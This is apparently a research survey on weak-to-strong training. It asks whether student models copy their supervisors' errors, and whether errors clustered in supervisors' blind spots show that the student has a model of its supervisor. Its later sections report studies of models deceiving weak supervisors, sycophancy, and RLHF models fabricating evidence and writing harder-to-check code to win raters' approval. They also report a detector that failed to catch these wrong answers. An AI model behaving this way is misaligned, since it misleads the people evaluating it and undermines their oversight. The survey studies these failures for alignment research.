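### Agreement on right and wrong labels

The agreement rate is the share of test inputs on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Part of it consists of shared right answers, and subtracting either model's accuracy removes these:

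$$\text{agreement}-\text{supervisor accuracy}=\text{inherited errors}-\text{new errors where the supervisor was right}$$

$$\text{agreement}-\text{student accuracy}=\text{inherited errors}-\text{corrected errors}$$

With plain fine-tuning, students' agreement with their supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on all three tasks. By the first identity, students in those cases repeated more of their supervisor's errors than they made new ones on inputs the supervisor had labelled correctly.

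The auxiliary confidence loss changed this. If $\hat f$ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1, and CE is cross-entropy with the target written first, the loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde y,f)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat f,f)$$

where $\alpha$ grows during the first part of training. This is the same as training on the blended label $(1-\alpha)\tilde y+\alpha\hat f$. Suppose $\alpha=0.6$ and the student leans towards "positive" on a review that the supervisor calls negative. The blended label is then 0.6, so it no longer pushes the student across to "negative". The loss lowered agreement mainly on inputs where the supervisor was wrong. In a handful of settings where it worked best, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. By the second identity, those students corrected more of the supervisor's errors than they repeated.

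Burns and colleagues also found that larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to imitate those errors. They suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to fit, at least when there is little fine-tuning data.

### The task first, the errors later

In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the true labels often rose and then fell well before it had seen every training example once. It can't have been memorizing examples through repetition, so it was probably learning something general about the supervisor's mistakes. The theories of early stopping also predict that the student learns the true pattern first and the supervisor's errors later.

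Burns and colleagues estimated the harm from training too long by using true labels to pick the best moment to stop, which a real user could not do. Stopping then raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 in text classification, compared with the end of training. In text classification, it was also about 10 points better than choosing the moment by agreement with the weak labels. With the confidence loss, stopping at the best moment helped much less.

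More data can have the same effect as longer training. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large distillation study by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the weak-to-strong gain in language models, even when the student had far more capacity than its teacher.

### Errors the student can simulate

To find out whether the kind of error matters, Burns and colleagues built supervisors whose errors they controlled. They took a language model's internal features for a set of science questions and trained linear classifiers on only the first $k$ of them. A student with all the features can reproduce any such supervisor exactly, by putting zero weight on the rest. They compared three kinds of weak label:

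| Weak labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| From a classifier with fewer features | Little improvement on the supervisor |
| True labels with random flips, at the same accuracy | Much more accurate than the labels |
| From a classifier with 300 features, plus random flips | Close to the accuracy of the 300-feature classifier |

The third result is what the projection account predicts, since the student can express the 300-feature classifier's errors but not the random flips.

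In a second test, on ordinary text datasets, they flipped true labels until the error rate equalled a real supervisor's. They chose the labels at random, from the longest or shortest inputs, or from the inputs where a student trained on true labels was least confident or most confident in the right answer. The PGR varied widely with the choice. Students learned the errors on the longest inputs much faster than a real supervisor's errors, and with random flips they often kept improving throughout training.

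In the most extreme test, every question included a sentence stating the supervisor's verdict, so the student could copy the supervisor by reading one word. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to about 0.05. Real students usually have no feature that makes copying this easy, which may be one reason they don't copy more.

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) also found that consistent errors do more damage than random ones. Using labels written by a language model, they trained a model with about 395 million parameters to pick an option for a message, such as the department that should handle it. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong ones lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing the same share with the option most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points.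 Each figure comes from a single run, though, and they chose the confusable options using the test items, which may exaggerate the difference. They also didn't try a fixed but implausible wrong option, so it is unclear whether the consistency of the errors or their plausibility caused the larger drop.

### Measuring how far two models' errors overlap

Goel and colleagues measured the overlap between two models' errors with CAPA, their version of error consistency. If models 1 and 2 give option $o$ the probabilities $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$, their observed agreement is

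$$c^p_{\text{obs}}=\text{average over inputs of }\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

which is the chance that they would agree if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. With two options per question, the agreement expected from unrelated models is

$$c^p_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)$$

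With more options, the second term is smaller, because two wrong answers can differ. CAPA is $(c^p_{\text{obs}}-c^p_{\text{exp}})/(1-c^p_{\text{exp}})$, the same formula as before.

In one of their examples, two models answer two yes/no questions. The first gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the second gives 0.7 and 0.6, and the right answers are "yes" and "no". Both models are right on the first question and wrong on the second, so error consistency is a perfect 1. The observed agreement is 0.61 and the expected agreement is about 0.51, so CAPA is only 0.21. CAPA is lower because it takes into account that the second model was nearly undecided.

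The correlation Goel and colleagues found between overlap and gain comes largely from differences between tasks. For a given task, overlap varied little from one pair of models to another, so the correlation is of limited help in choosing between supervisors. They also dropped three weaker supervisors after some of their students got worse with training. Because they measured overlap before training, the correlation doesn't show which errors a student picked up from the labels.

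### Failing on the same inputs without copying

A student and its supervisor can make the same mistakes because the same inputs are hard for both. If a question has only two possible answers, two models that both get it wrong must give the same answer. Every such match meets the definition of an inherited error, even if the student would have made the same mistake after training on perfect labels.

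Two models can make similar kinds of mistakes before either one learns from the other. *CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) sorted language models' mistakes on mathematics problems into categories and compared how common each category was. The rank correlation was 0.79 between Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, but only 0.43 to 0.46 between the Qwen and Llama families. None of these models had trained on another's weak labels in the study. Wu, He and colleagues suggest that models in one family fail in similar ways because they share design choices and training data.

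This finding is about kinds of mistakes, so two models with identical error profiles could still fail on entirely different problems. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about experiments like those of Burns and colleagues, in which the supervisor and student came from the same model family.

Khan and Misri's model was wrong on about 40% of the test items where an independent language model disputed the official answer, compared with 12% of the others. The independent model had played no part in producing the training labels. However, only 3.5% of the items were disputed, and the official answer may have been wrong in some of those cases.

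Wrong test answers are a separate confound, because two models that both answer correctly are then marked as sharing an error. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how large this effect can be. GPT-5.5 had to choose which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence, and it scored 85.4% against the original test labels and 95.6% after lexicographers corrected them.

Errors can also be concentrated on hard inputs even when every training label is correct. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models only on easy chess puzzles, using the correct moves as labels. On difficult puzzles, the models did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

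Shared difficulty could also explain the finding about size. Fewer inputs are hard for a larger student, so it will agree with fewer of the supervisor's errors even if it copies them as readily as a smaller student does. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### The same student trained on true labels

The way to separate copying from shared difficulty is to train a second copy of the student on true labels, with the same inputs and settings, and compare the two copies input by input. Call the weakly trained student $f$ and the other copy $f^*$. For any group of inputs $G$, the effect of the weak labels on inherited errors is

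$$\Delta(G)=\mathbb P(f=\tilde y\neq y\mid G)-\mathbb P(f^*=\tilde y\neq y\mid G)$$

If both copies fail equally often on the supervisor's mistakes, $\Delta$ is zero and shared difficulty can explain all of the overlap. The comparison needs several runs because training is partly random. When Goel and colleagues trained on a different random half of the data, about 11% of the predictions changed, even with true labels. Khan and Misri report a similar figure, 9.5%, for runs that differed only in their random seed.

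Goel and colleagues came close to this control when they grouped test inputs by whether the supervisor and a true-label copy were right. They reported the student's accuracy in each group but not the size of the groups, which the models' average accuracies make it possible to estimate. The supervisor was right on 79.2% of inputs, the true-label copy on 86.3%, and at least one of the two on 89.2%. Per 1,000 inputs, that gives roughly:

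| | Inputs | Weakly trained student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 763 | 21 |
| Only the supervisor right | 29 | 17 |
| Only the true-label copy right | 100 | 28 |
| Both wrong | 108 | 95 |

The supervisor is wrong on 208 inputs. The student repeats the wrong answer on 123 of them (59%), and the true-label copy fails on 108 (52%), so $\Delta$ is only about seven percentage points on the supervisor's mistakes. The true-label copy also gets 95 of the student's 123 wrong, so most of the errors the student shares with the supervisor would probably have occurred without any weak labels.

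These figures are approximate because the group accuracies are averages over datasets whose groups differ in size. They imply 161 student errors per 1,000, while the student's reported accuracy implies 175. If all 14 missing errors were on inputs the supervisor got wrong, the student's error rate on those inputs would be 66%, and $\Delta$ would be 14 points. Goel and colleagues used the confidence loss, so plain fine-tuning might have produced more copying. Their true-label copy learned from the supervisor's half of the training data instead of the student's, so it was not a perfect match.

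The same results show no sign that students copy more errors from supervisors in their own family. On inputs where only the true-label copy was right, students corrected 72.6% of the errors of supervisors from their own family and 71.7% of the errors of other supervisors, a negligible difference. Models of one family may still fail in similar ways.

### When the labels cause most of the errors

Copying seems to matter more when a language model labels data from a prompt alone. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) had large language models mark names and other specific terms in text, then trained a much smaller model on the labelled text. The table gives the smaller model's scores out of 100 on correctly labelled test texts.

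| Dataset | Trained on language-model labels | Trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| NoiseBench | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| CDR | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Wikigold | 70.3 | 79.7 |

Training on true labels removed between a third and two thirds of the shortfall from a perfect score, but only about a fifth of the student's errors in Goel and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason for the difference is that their supervisors had been fine-tuned on the task, whereas these labellers had to work out from a prompt what counts as a name and where it ends. A labeller that settles on the wrong convention applies it everywhere, which makes the error easy for the student to learn.

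The types of error fit this explanation. When the smaller model missed a name or got its boundaries wrong, the labelling model had also made an error at that place about 80% of the time. For names given the wrong type, the figure was 55%, so the smaller model made many of those errors by itself. Merdjanovska and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely passes on missed names and wrong boundaries. But they compared the model trained on true labels only by its total score, so some of the overlap could still be because both models found the same places difficult. The smaller models were also weaker than the models that labelled their data, the opposite of the weak-to-strong setting.

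*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* also compares totals, and reports that correcting the training labels roughly halved the gap between specialized systems and the best general language models.

### Where the copied errors are

No published study appears to have compared language models' errors with the local density of wrong weak labels. Existing measurements group inputs by whether the supervisor was right or by the type of error, and Xue and colleagues' label-free norm gives a single number for a whole dataset. These measurements don't show whether the training inputs near a given mistake also had wrong labels, so they can't directly test the claim that students keep their supervisors' errors where wrong labels are dense.

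When the supervisor was wrong but a copy of the strong model trained on true labels was right, Goel and colleagues' students were wrong on 44% of inputs from their training data and 28% of new inputs. The difference is indirect evidence that students partly memorized individual wrong labels. The matching errors on new inputs must come from a pattern in the supervisor's errors, from inputs that are hard for both models, or from chance.

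Researchers could measure the density of wrong labels fairly simply. For each test input, they could find the nearest training inputs in the student's pretrained representation and calculate the share with wrong weak labels. They could then compare the accuracy of the weakly trained student with that of its true-label copy at each level. If voting explains the copied errors, the gap between the two should widen sharply once wrong labels outnumber right ones, even on inputs the supervisor labelled correctly, because a local majority of wrong labels overrules those too. If shared difficulty is the main cause, both copies should get worse together. The choice of representation would matter, since two inputs that are close for one model may be far apart for another.

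Burns and colleagues found that rewarding students for giving the same answer to a question and its paraphrase did not improve performance on the text datasets they tested. This result bears on the expansion theory, because consistency corrects an error only if the paraphrases have better labels than the original. A language-model supervisor that misjudges a question will often misjudge its paraphrases too, whereas changing one word can change the label given by the rule based on "incredible".

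## Whether label fitting explains errors on the supervisor's blind spots

A supervisor's blind spots are the inputs on which it is usually wrong or can only guess. A student that only fits the supervisor's labels makes errors on these inputs too, so errors that cluster there don't by themselves show that the student has learned what its supervisor believes or can check.

### Clusters without a supervisor model

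The linear student in the five-group example uses only 500 inputs, their similarities and their labels. In case B, where the supervisor mislabels the whole first group, all of the student's errors on new inputs are in that group. It would make the same errors if a faulty sensor had produced the same labels. A student that votes among neighbours behaves the same way.

Clustering alone is therefore not evidence that the student has a supervisor model. If both explanations make the clusters equally probable, someone who thought a supervisor model was 10% likely before seeing the clusters should still think so afterwards.

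A supervisor model has to include something that can differ from the student's own estimate of the truth. The linear student computes only one number for each input, so it has no supervisor model. That number is trained to predict the supervisor's label, but if that were enough, every student would model its supervisor and the term would not be useful.

Explanations of the gap between students trained on weak labels and those trained on true labels don't usually involve a supervisor model either. Uzunoğlu and colleagues, for example, attribute the gap to the geometry of the data and to directions missing from the supervisor's representation.

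The argument shows only that label fitting is enough to produce these errors. A large language model can do much more than a linear student, so it may have made the same errors for another reason.

### Why the same errors reward imitation

Predicting the supervisor lowers the training loss most where the supervisor's errors are dense and regular, so we should also expect these clusters from a student that has a model of its supervisor.

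*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this incentive with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. The AI can predict what a security camera will show, and people train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can label only the cases they understand. Training could produce a "direct translator", which answers from the AI's own knowledge of what happened, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers wherever people label correctly. If the labellers make a mistake, only the human simulator reproduces it and therefore gets the lower training loss.

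The size of this advantage is easy to calculate if we measure loss in bits. A student pays $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for a label to which it gave probability $p$. Suppose one student knows the truth and treats the supervisor as wrong at random on a share $\alpha$ of inputs, while another predicts every weak label exactly. Over $n$ labels, the second student saves

$$n\,\Big[-\alpha\log_2\alpha-(1-\alpha)\log_2(1-\alpha)\Big]\ \text{bits}$$

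With $\alpha=0.2$, the saving is 0.72 bits per label, or 361 bits for the 500 labels in the five-group example. A Bayesian student whose prior favors simple explanations will switch to imitation once the saving exceeds the extra bits needed to describe the supervisor.

In case A, the student's features can't predict which labels are wrong, so it can't imitate the supervisor's errors and has no bits to save. In case B, it can save the full 361 bits, but it doesn't need a description of the supervisor to do so. A much shorter rule is enough: "give the true answer, except in the first group, where it is reversed". Picking one group out of five takes less than three bits. A student can therefore reach the lowest possible loss on a dense error region by learning an exception.

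A model of the supervisor takes fewer bits to describe than a list of exceptions when many exceptions have one cause. For example, a person who labels long film reviews after reading only the first paragraph will miss late changes of mind, sarcasm that becomes clear only at the end, and praise that follows a long complaint. If there are 50 such kinds of mistake and each takes 20 bits to describe, the list takes 1,000 bits, so a 600-bit description of the labeller's habit is shorter. With only ten kinds of mistake, the list is shorter, at 200 bits.

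The two students would also behave differently on new kinds of input, because only the student with the description can work out exceptions for which it has seen no labels.

### How far simplicity protects the student

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, which may favour the truth over the supervisor's version of it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why pretrained students, which can already express the truth easily, correct errors. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, which the paper cites, strong students recovered more of the performance gap when they were first trained on unlabelled text related to the task, presumably because this made the task more prominent in their features.

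A strong student may also be unable to imitate its supervisor exactly. Suppose a supervisor picks at random between two readings of "incredible" for each review. A student might be able to represent each reading as a consistent rule but not the random mixture, so having all of the supervisor's concepts is not enough for imitation. The student may need considerably more capacity than its supervisor, so imitation could become a bigger problem as the gap between them grows.

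This protection is limited because, as Harris and colleagues point out, some errors are both simple and systematic. Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user regardless of the facts, is a simple rule that can reduce loss a lot if raters like agreement.

Christiano and colleagues also doubt that simplicity always favours honesty. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a way to express the AI's knowledge in human concepts, so the translator is simpler for a modest AI. But as the AI becomes more advanced, the translation gets longer while the human model stays the same size, and the simulator could eventually become the simpler of the two. For example, if an AI represents the world as atoms or fields, translating even the number of people in a room requires a complicated function.

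Their standard is deliberately strict because they look for any plausible case in which a training method fails. They are confident that a student that needs 10,000 examples to learn honest answers can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. At that rate, probably none of the examples is mislabelled. A supervisor that is wrong 20% of the time would mislabel 2,000 of them. But students in weak-to-strong experiments correct many errors at such rates, so real training is far from the worst case, at least with current data sizes and models.

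More data weakens the protection, since imitation saves more bits as $n$ grows while the number of bits needed to describe the supervisor is fixed. Halving the weight of every weak label only doubles the number of labels at which imitation starts to shorten the total description. A student could avoid this by capping the total weight of the weak labels. If they never count for more than 200 full labels at $\alpha=0.2$, imitation can save at most 144 bits, so it never shortens the total description when the supervisor model takes more bits than that to describe. Stopping training early has a loosely similar effect, though nobody has worked out a limit of this kind for a real language model.

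### The failures that Yang and colleagues called deception

Yang and colleagues made an early attempt to show that students fail selectively in their supervisors' blind spots. They trained a weak and a strong model on true labels and counted an input as known to a model if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. This splits the inputs into four regions, the most worrying of which contains inputs known to the strong model but not to the weak one.

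They then trained one student on the weak model's harmlessness labels alone, and another on the same labels plus a conflicting goal. In the "explicit" version, an extra loss pushed the student further towards the harmful answer whenever it already preferred that answer. In the "implicit" version, the student also trained on 4,000 correctly labelled examples about helpfulness. Some inputs that the first student got right, the second got wrong. The deception score is the share of these newly wrong inputs that only the strong model knows:

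$$\text{deception score}=\frac{\text{newly wrong inputs that only the strong model knows}}{\text{all newly wrong inputs}}$$

In reward modelling, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest supervisor. The scores rose with the gap in ability between the two models. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student detects the limits of the supervisor's knowledge and gives up accuracy where the supervisor can't detect errors. In reward modelling, the student could infer those limits from the supervisor's probabilities. But the effect also appeared in a second set of experiments, where the supervisor only picked the better of two replies.

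A weak training signal may be enough to explain it. Let $t$ be the probability that the supervisor gives to the right answer on a training input, and $m$ the student's. Without the conflict, the loss is lowest at $m=t$. The explicit conflict adds $-\alpha\ln(1-m)$ whenever $m$ is below one half, where $\alpha$ now stands for the strength of the conflict. As long as the student stays below one half, the value of $m$ that minimizes the combined loss is

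$$m=\frac{t}{1+\alpha}$$

In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.5. If the supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, a student that starts below one half settles at $0.6/1.5=0.4$ and stays wrong. If the supervisor's probability is 0.9, the formula gives $0.9/1.5=0.6$, so training raises the student's probability above one half. The extra loss then disappears, and the student's probability continues to rise towards 0.9.

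The threshold is $t=(1+\alpha)/2=0.75$, which Yang and colleagues also use to decide what the supervisor knows. With these settings, the conflict can keep a student's answer wrong only on inputs that count as unknown to the supervisor. The loss function therefore limits these errors to the supervisor's blind spots without the student having to identify them.

This calculation treats each training input separately. A real student shares its weights across inputs and is tested on new ones, so some failures should spread to inputs that the supervisor knows. The calculation could also be tested. At a conflict strength of 0.25, the dividing line moves to 0.625, so failures should become much rarer where the supervisor's probability is between 0.625 and 0.75. Yang and colleagues found lower deception scores at 0.25, but in the experiments with rankings, which use a different loss.

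The implicit conflict has no such dividing line, but one of their examples suggests that signal strength matters there as well. A user asks how to steal electricity, and the models judge which of two replies is harmless. These are the probabilities they gave to the right one:

| Model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Weak model, true labels | 0.43 |
| Strong model, true labels | 0.99 |
| Student, weak labels only | 0.53 |
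| Student, weak labels and helpfulness data | 0.30 |

The figure of 0.99 is for a different copy of the strong model. The student trained on weak labels was barely right before the conflict began. The helpfulness data lowered its score by about 0.97 in log-odds, $\ln(m/(1-m))$. The same drop would take a score of 0.90 only to 0.77, which is still right. If the helpfulness data lowered the log-odds of every answer equally, only answers with a score below about 0.72 would become wrong, and a student's scores are likely to be low where its supervisor's labels are unreliable.

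Yang and colleagues also tried training the student only on examples that the weak model had labelled correctly and with high confidence. The deception scores didn't improve, which they take as a sign that students have a deeper mechanism for detecting what their supervisors don't know. But this filter removes every label from the supervisor's blind spots, so the student gets even less information about them. Theories of label spreading give no guarantee for inputs without labelled neighbours. Giving uncertain labels less weight also helped little, probably for the same reason. Results did improve when the weak model trained an intermediate model, which then labelled data for the strong one. An intermediate model can supply useful labels for some inputs that the weak model can't judge.

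The results on model size are harder to explain this way. With GPT-2-XL as the supervisor, the deception score grew faster than the share of inputs that only the strong model knew. Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive. However, if only weakly held answers can flip, the score should be compared with the share of weakly held answers that fall among these inputs, not with these inputs' share of the total. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so it is unclear how precise these differences are.

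Students made errors in the same region even without a conflicting goal. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether these errors come from deception or from a higher rate of wrong labels there. One test would be to make true labels uncertain in randomly chosen regions, without using a weak model. If the students' failures moved to those regions, a weak signal would be enough to cause them.

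### Wrong answers that the supervisor would not give

If correct labels are a local minority, a student that fits labels will get some inputs wrong that its supervisor got right. A student that predicts its supervisor's verdict and repeats it should rarely make such errors. In the first group of case C, the student gets even the 20 correctly labelled inputs wrong, whereas an accurate imitator would get them right. Errors on correctly labelled inputs surrounded by wrong labels therefore favour label fitting over imitation, provided that a copy of the student trained on true labels doesn't make them too.

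A student could also use a model of its supervisor without copying any verdicts. If it represented what the supervisor can check, it might answer carelessly or dishonestly where the supervisor can't, and its errors there could take any form. Osooli and colleagues looked for errors of this kind in a follow-up to Yang and colleagues' work. They measured the share of a student's errors in which it scored the right reply below 0.25 while the supervisor scored it between 0.25 and 0.75. They used two datasets of human preferences between chatbot replies and trained each model either by fine-tuning on preferred replies or by reinforcement learning.

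| Dataset | Supervisor's training | Student's training | Standard deviation of student's scores | Share of errors in blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.12 | 0.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 0.13 | 1.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | 0.12 | 0.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 0.30 | 45.7% |
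| HH-RLHF | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.16 | 2.3% |
| HH-RLHF | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 0.20 | 16.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | 0.16 | 4.0% |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 | 7.3% |

The share rises with the spread of the student's scores (rank correlation 0.93 across the eight settings, 0.89 without the most extreme one). Osooli and colleagues propose using the spread as an early warning sign.

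Part of this correlation follows from the spread of the student's scores. If the scores centre on one half, a score below 0.25 is more than two standard deviations from the centre in the first row and less than one in the fourth. A student with more spread-out scores will make a larger number of confident errors of every kind, whatever its supervisor is like. Evidence that these errors cluster in blind spots would require the share that falls there to be higher than the share of all inputs on which the supervisor is undecided. If a supervisor is undecided on 90% of all inputs, about 90% of randomly placed errors will fall in its blind spots.

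The share also depended on how the supervisor was trained. Among students trained by reinforcement learning, it was much higher on the first dataset when the supervisor was trained that way too, but lower on the second. Osooli and colleagues conclude that the way a supervisor learned affects where its blind spots are. But each student trained on its own supervisor's labels, so students that only fit labels would also differ from one supervisor to another.

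### Changing the supervisor without retraining the student

A more direct test is to leave the student's weights alone and change only who it is told will evaluate its answers. If its errors change as a result, new labels can't be the cause. Harris and colleagues built students that respond to such a change, in order to get better behaviour from flawed feedback. They added a description of the evaluator to each training prompt, then replaced it after training with a description of a better evaluator.

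In one experiment by Harris and colleagues, a language model with seven billion parameters judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Half the answers were wrong. The model received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and a reward of $s$ for accepting one, where $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt stated $s$ as a "suggestibility level" of 33% to 100%. After training, the researchers set the level to 0%, which did not appear in training.

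| Training prompts | Rate of false agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Random descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages in the last row don't show that the student learned to use the description in six of the nine training runs and remained sycophantic in the other three. Across all nine runs, false agreement also rose steadily as the stated suggestibility increased, although the weights stayed the same. These students have an internal variable that represents the evaluator and affects their answers, so they meet the definition of having a supervisor model.

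These students acquired their supervisor model by fitting rewards, however. Rejecting a wrong answer earns a higher reward than accepting it whenever the stated level is below 67%. A student that learns to reject below 67% will also reject at 0%, even if it doesn't understand what the number describes. Without the description, accepting and rejecting a wrong answer both earned an average reward of 1, so the other students would not have raised their average reward by becoming more honest. Label fitting and a supervisor model are therefore not always competing explanations, since label fitting can produce a supervisor model if the prompts describe the supervisor and the rewards depend on the description.

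The other experiment required the student to understand a new description in words. Harris and colleagues trained a model on political texts written from four points of view, two progressive and two conservative, and named the point of view in each prompt. They then asked for an evaluator who was "unbiased", a word that had not appeared in any training description. Another language model graded the students as even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without descriptions. The original model scored 82.0% before the biased training. The students may have understood what an unbiased evaluator wants, but they could also have become more balanced by blending what they had learned for the progressive and conservative descriptions, since "unbiased" lies between them.

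The control students are more relevant to ordinary weak-to-strong training, in which nobody describes the supervisor. In the arithmetic task, their errors stayed at about the same high rate whatever evaluator the prompt described. This is weak evidence that they had no supervisor model, because a percentage that had never predicted reward may have meant nothing to them. A better test would use descriptions that a pretrained model already understands, such as "the grader has not read the passage". Changing the description would also have to affect the model more after weak training than before it, since chatbots already adapt to their audience.

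### Training on ratings of the student's own answers

Theories of voting, expansion and projection assume a fixed set of inputs and labels. Developers usually also train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The student writes answers, a reward model trained on human ratings scores them, and the student learns to write more of what scores well. The answers it trains on therefore change as it learns, and they move towards whatever the raters overvalue.

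Label fitting can fill a supervisor's blind spots with errors even if the student has no information about the supervisor. Suppose a student's answers are 50% correct, 45% plainly wrong and 5% wrong but persuasive. Raters approve 90% of the correct answers, 20% of the plainly wrong ones and 95% of the persuasive ones. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the frequencies to total 100%.

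| Rounds | Correct | Plainly wrong | Wrong but persuasive | All answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 59% | 28% |
| 1 | 77% | 15% | 8% | 80% | 46% |
| 10 | 85% | 0% | 15% | 91% | 95% |
| 50 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 93% | 95% |

At first the ratings make the student more accurate by removing the errors that raters can see. Later the student becomes less accurate than it was at the start, while approval keeps rising. After ten rounds, the raters miss nearly all the remaining errors. The procedure only counts approvals, so no part of it represents the raters.

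*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this pattern in real models. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to judge whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote programs, and computer science students had ten minutes to check each one. The model was rewarded if its program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how these students checked code.

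After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, but the answers were hardly more correct. People accepted wrong answers 24 points more often on the story questions and 18 points more often on the programs. The new errors were harder to spot because the models made up supporting evidence from the stories and wrote programs that were less readable and had fewer of the common mistakes people look for.

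Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as impossible to answer from the shortened stories. The reward models weren't given the stories at all, so they could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded. In the programming task, the code also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

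Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with a newer student, the full stories and one of the two reward models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the student no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the other settings or the study with human judges, and they still consider the general risk real.

The dispute strengthens the case for weak signal as an explanation. When neither the student nor the reward model could see the facts, truth had almost no effect on reward, and the student could learn little except persuasion. When both could see the facts, the student learned to use them. But weak signal alone was not enough to make the student give up accuracy for reward. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept their newer student and other changes, accuracy barely improved, but the student still didn't sacrifice it to gain reward.

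### Observations that could separate the explanations

The best place to look for a supervisor model is a blind spot for which the student has no labels. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which review proposals for telling direct translators from human simulators, describe a robber who hides a theft by raising a screen in front of the camera, a little faster at each attempt. At some speed, the screen goes up between two frames and a person watching the video can no longer notice it. A student that simulates the viewer will suddenly change its answer at that speed. A label-fitting student might also do so if it had trained on labelled attempts at many speeds, but without those labels there is no reason to expect its answer to change at exactly that point.

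The Alignment Research Center discusses looking inside the student, by checking whether its activations help another model predict human behaviour, such as how unsure a person would be. Finding this information wouldn't show that the student uses it to answer, because a language model may have learned it in pretraining. Researchers would have to change the information in the activations and see whether the answers change.

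Failing to find a variable for the evaluator would also be inconclusive, because a network could store the information in a form that is hard to read. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had found deliberately planted misbehaviour almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance at detecting their RLHF models' wrong answers. Researchers could usefully test such methods on students trained with evaluator descriptions, because those students are known to contain a variable for the evaluator.

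The third possible explanation for clusters is shared difficulty, the overlap in errors that Goel and colleagues measured before any weak training. The table compares what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies, and the last column marks which explanations make the same prediction.

| Observation | Label fitting | Shared difficulty | Supervisor model | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
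| Errors cluster where the supervisor is wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | **All three** |
| The student is confidently wrong where the supervisor is undecided | Possible | Possible | Possible | **All three** |
| The true-label copy makes fewer errors in the cluster | Yes | No | Yes | Label fitting, supervisor model |
| Reliable labels for the region reduce the errors | Yes | No | Yes | Label fitting, supervisor model |
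| Ratings of the student's own answers increase the share of errors that raters miss | Yes | No | Yes | Label fitting, supervisor model |
| Errors follow a new description of the supervisor, after training with descriptions | Yes | No | Yes | Label fitting, supervisor model |
| Unlike its true-label copy, the student is wrong on correctly labelled inputs among mostly wrong labels | Yes | No | No, if it predicts the supervisor accurately | Shared difficulty, supervisor model |
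| Errors follow a new description of the supervisor, after training without descriptions | No | No | Yes, if the student understands the description | Label fitting, shared difficulty |
| Unlike its true-label copy, the student makes the supervisor's mistake on a new kind of input with no similar labels | No | No | Yes | Label fitting, shared difficulty |
| Changing an internal variable for the supervisor's verdict changes the answer | No | No | Yes | Label fitting, shared difficulty |
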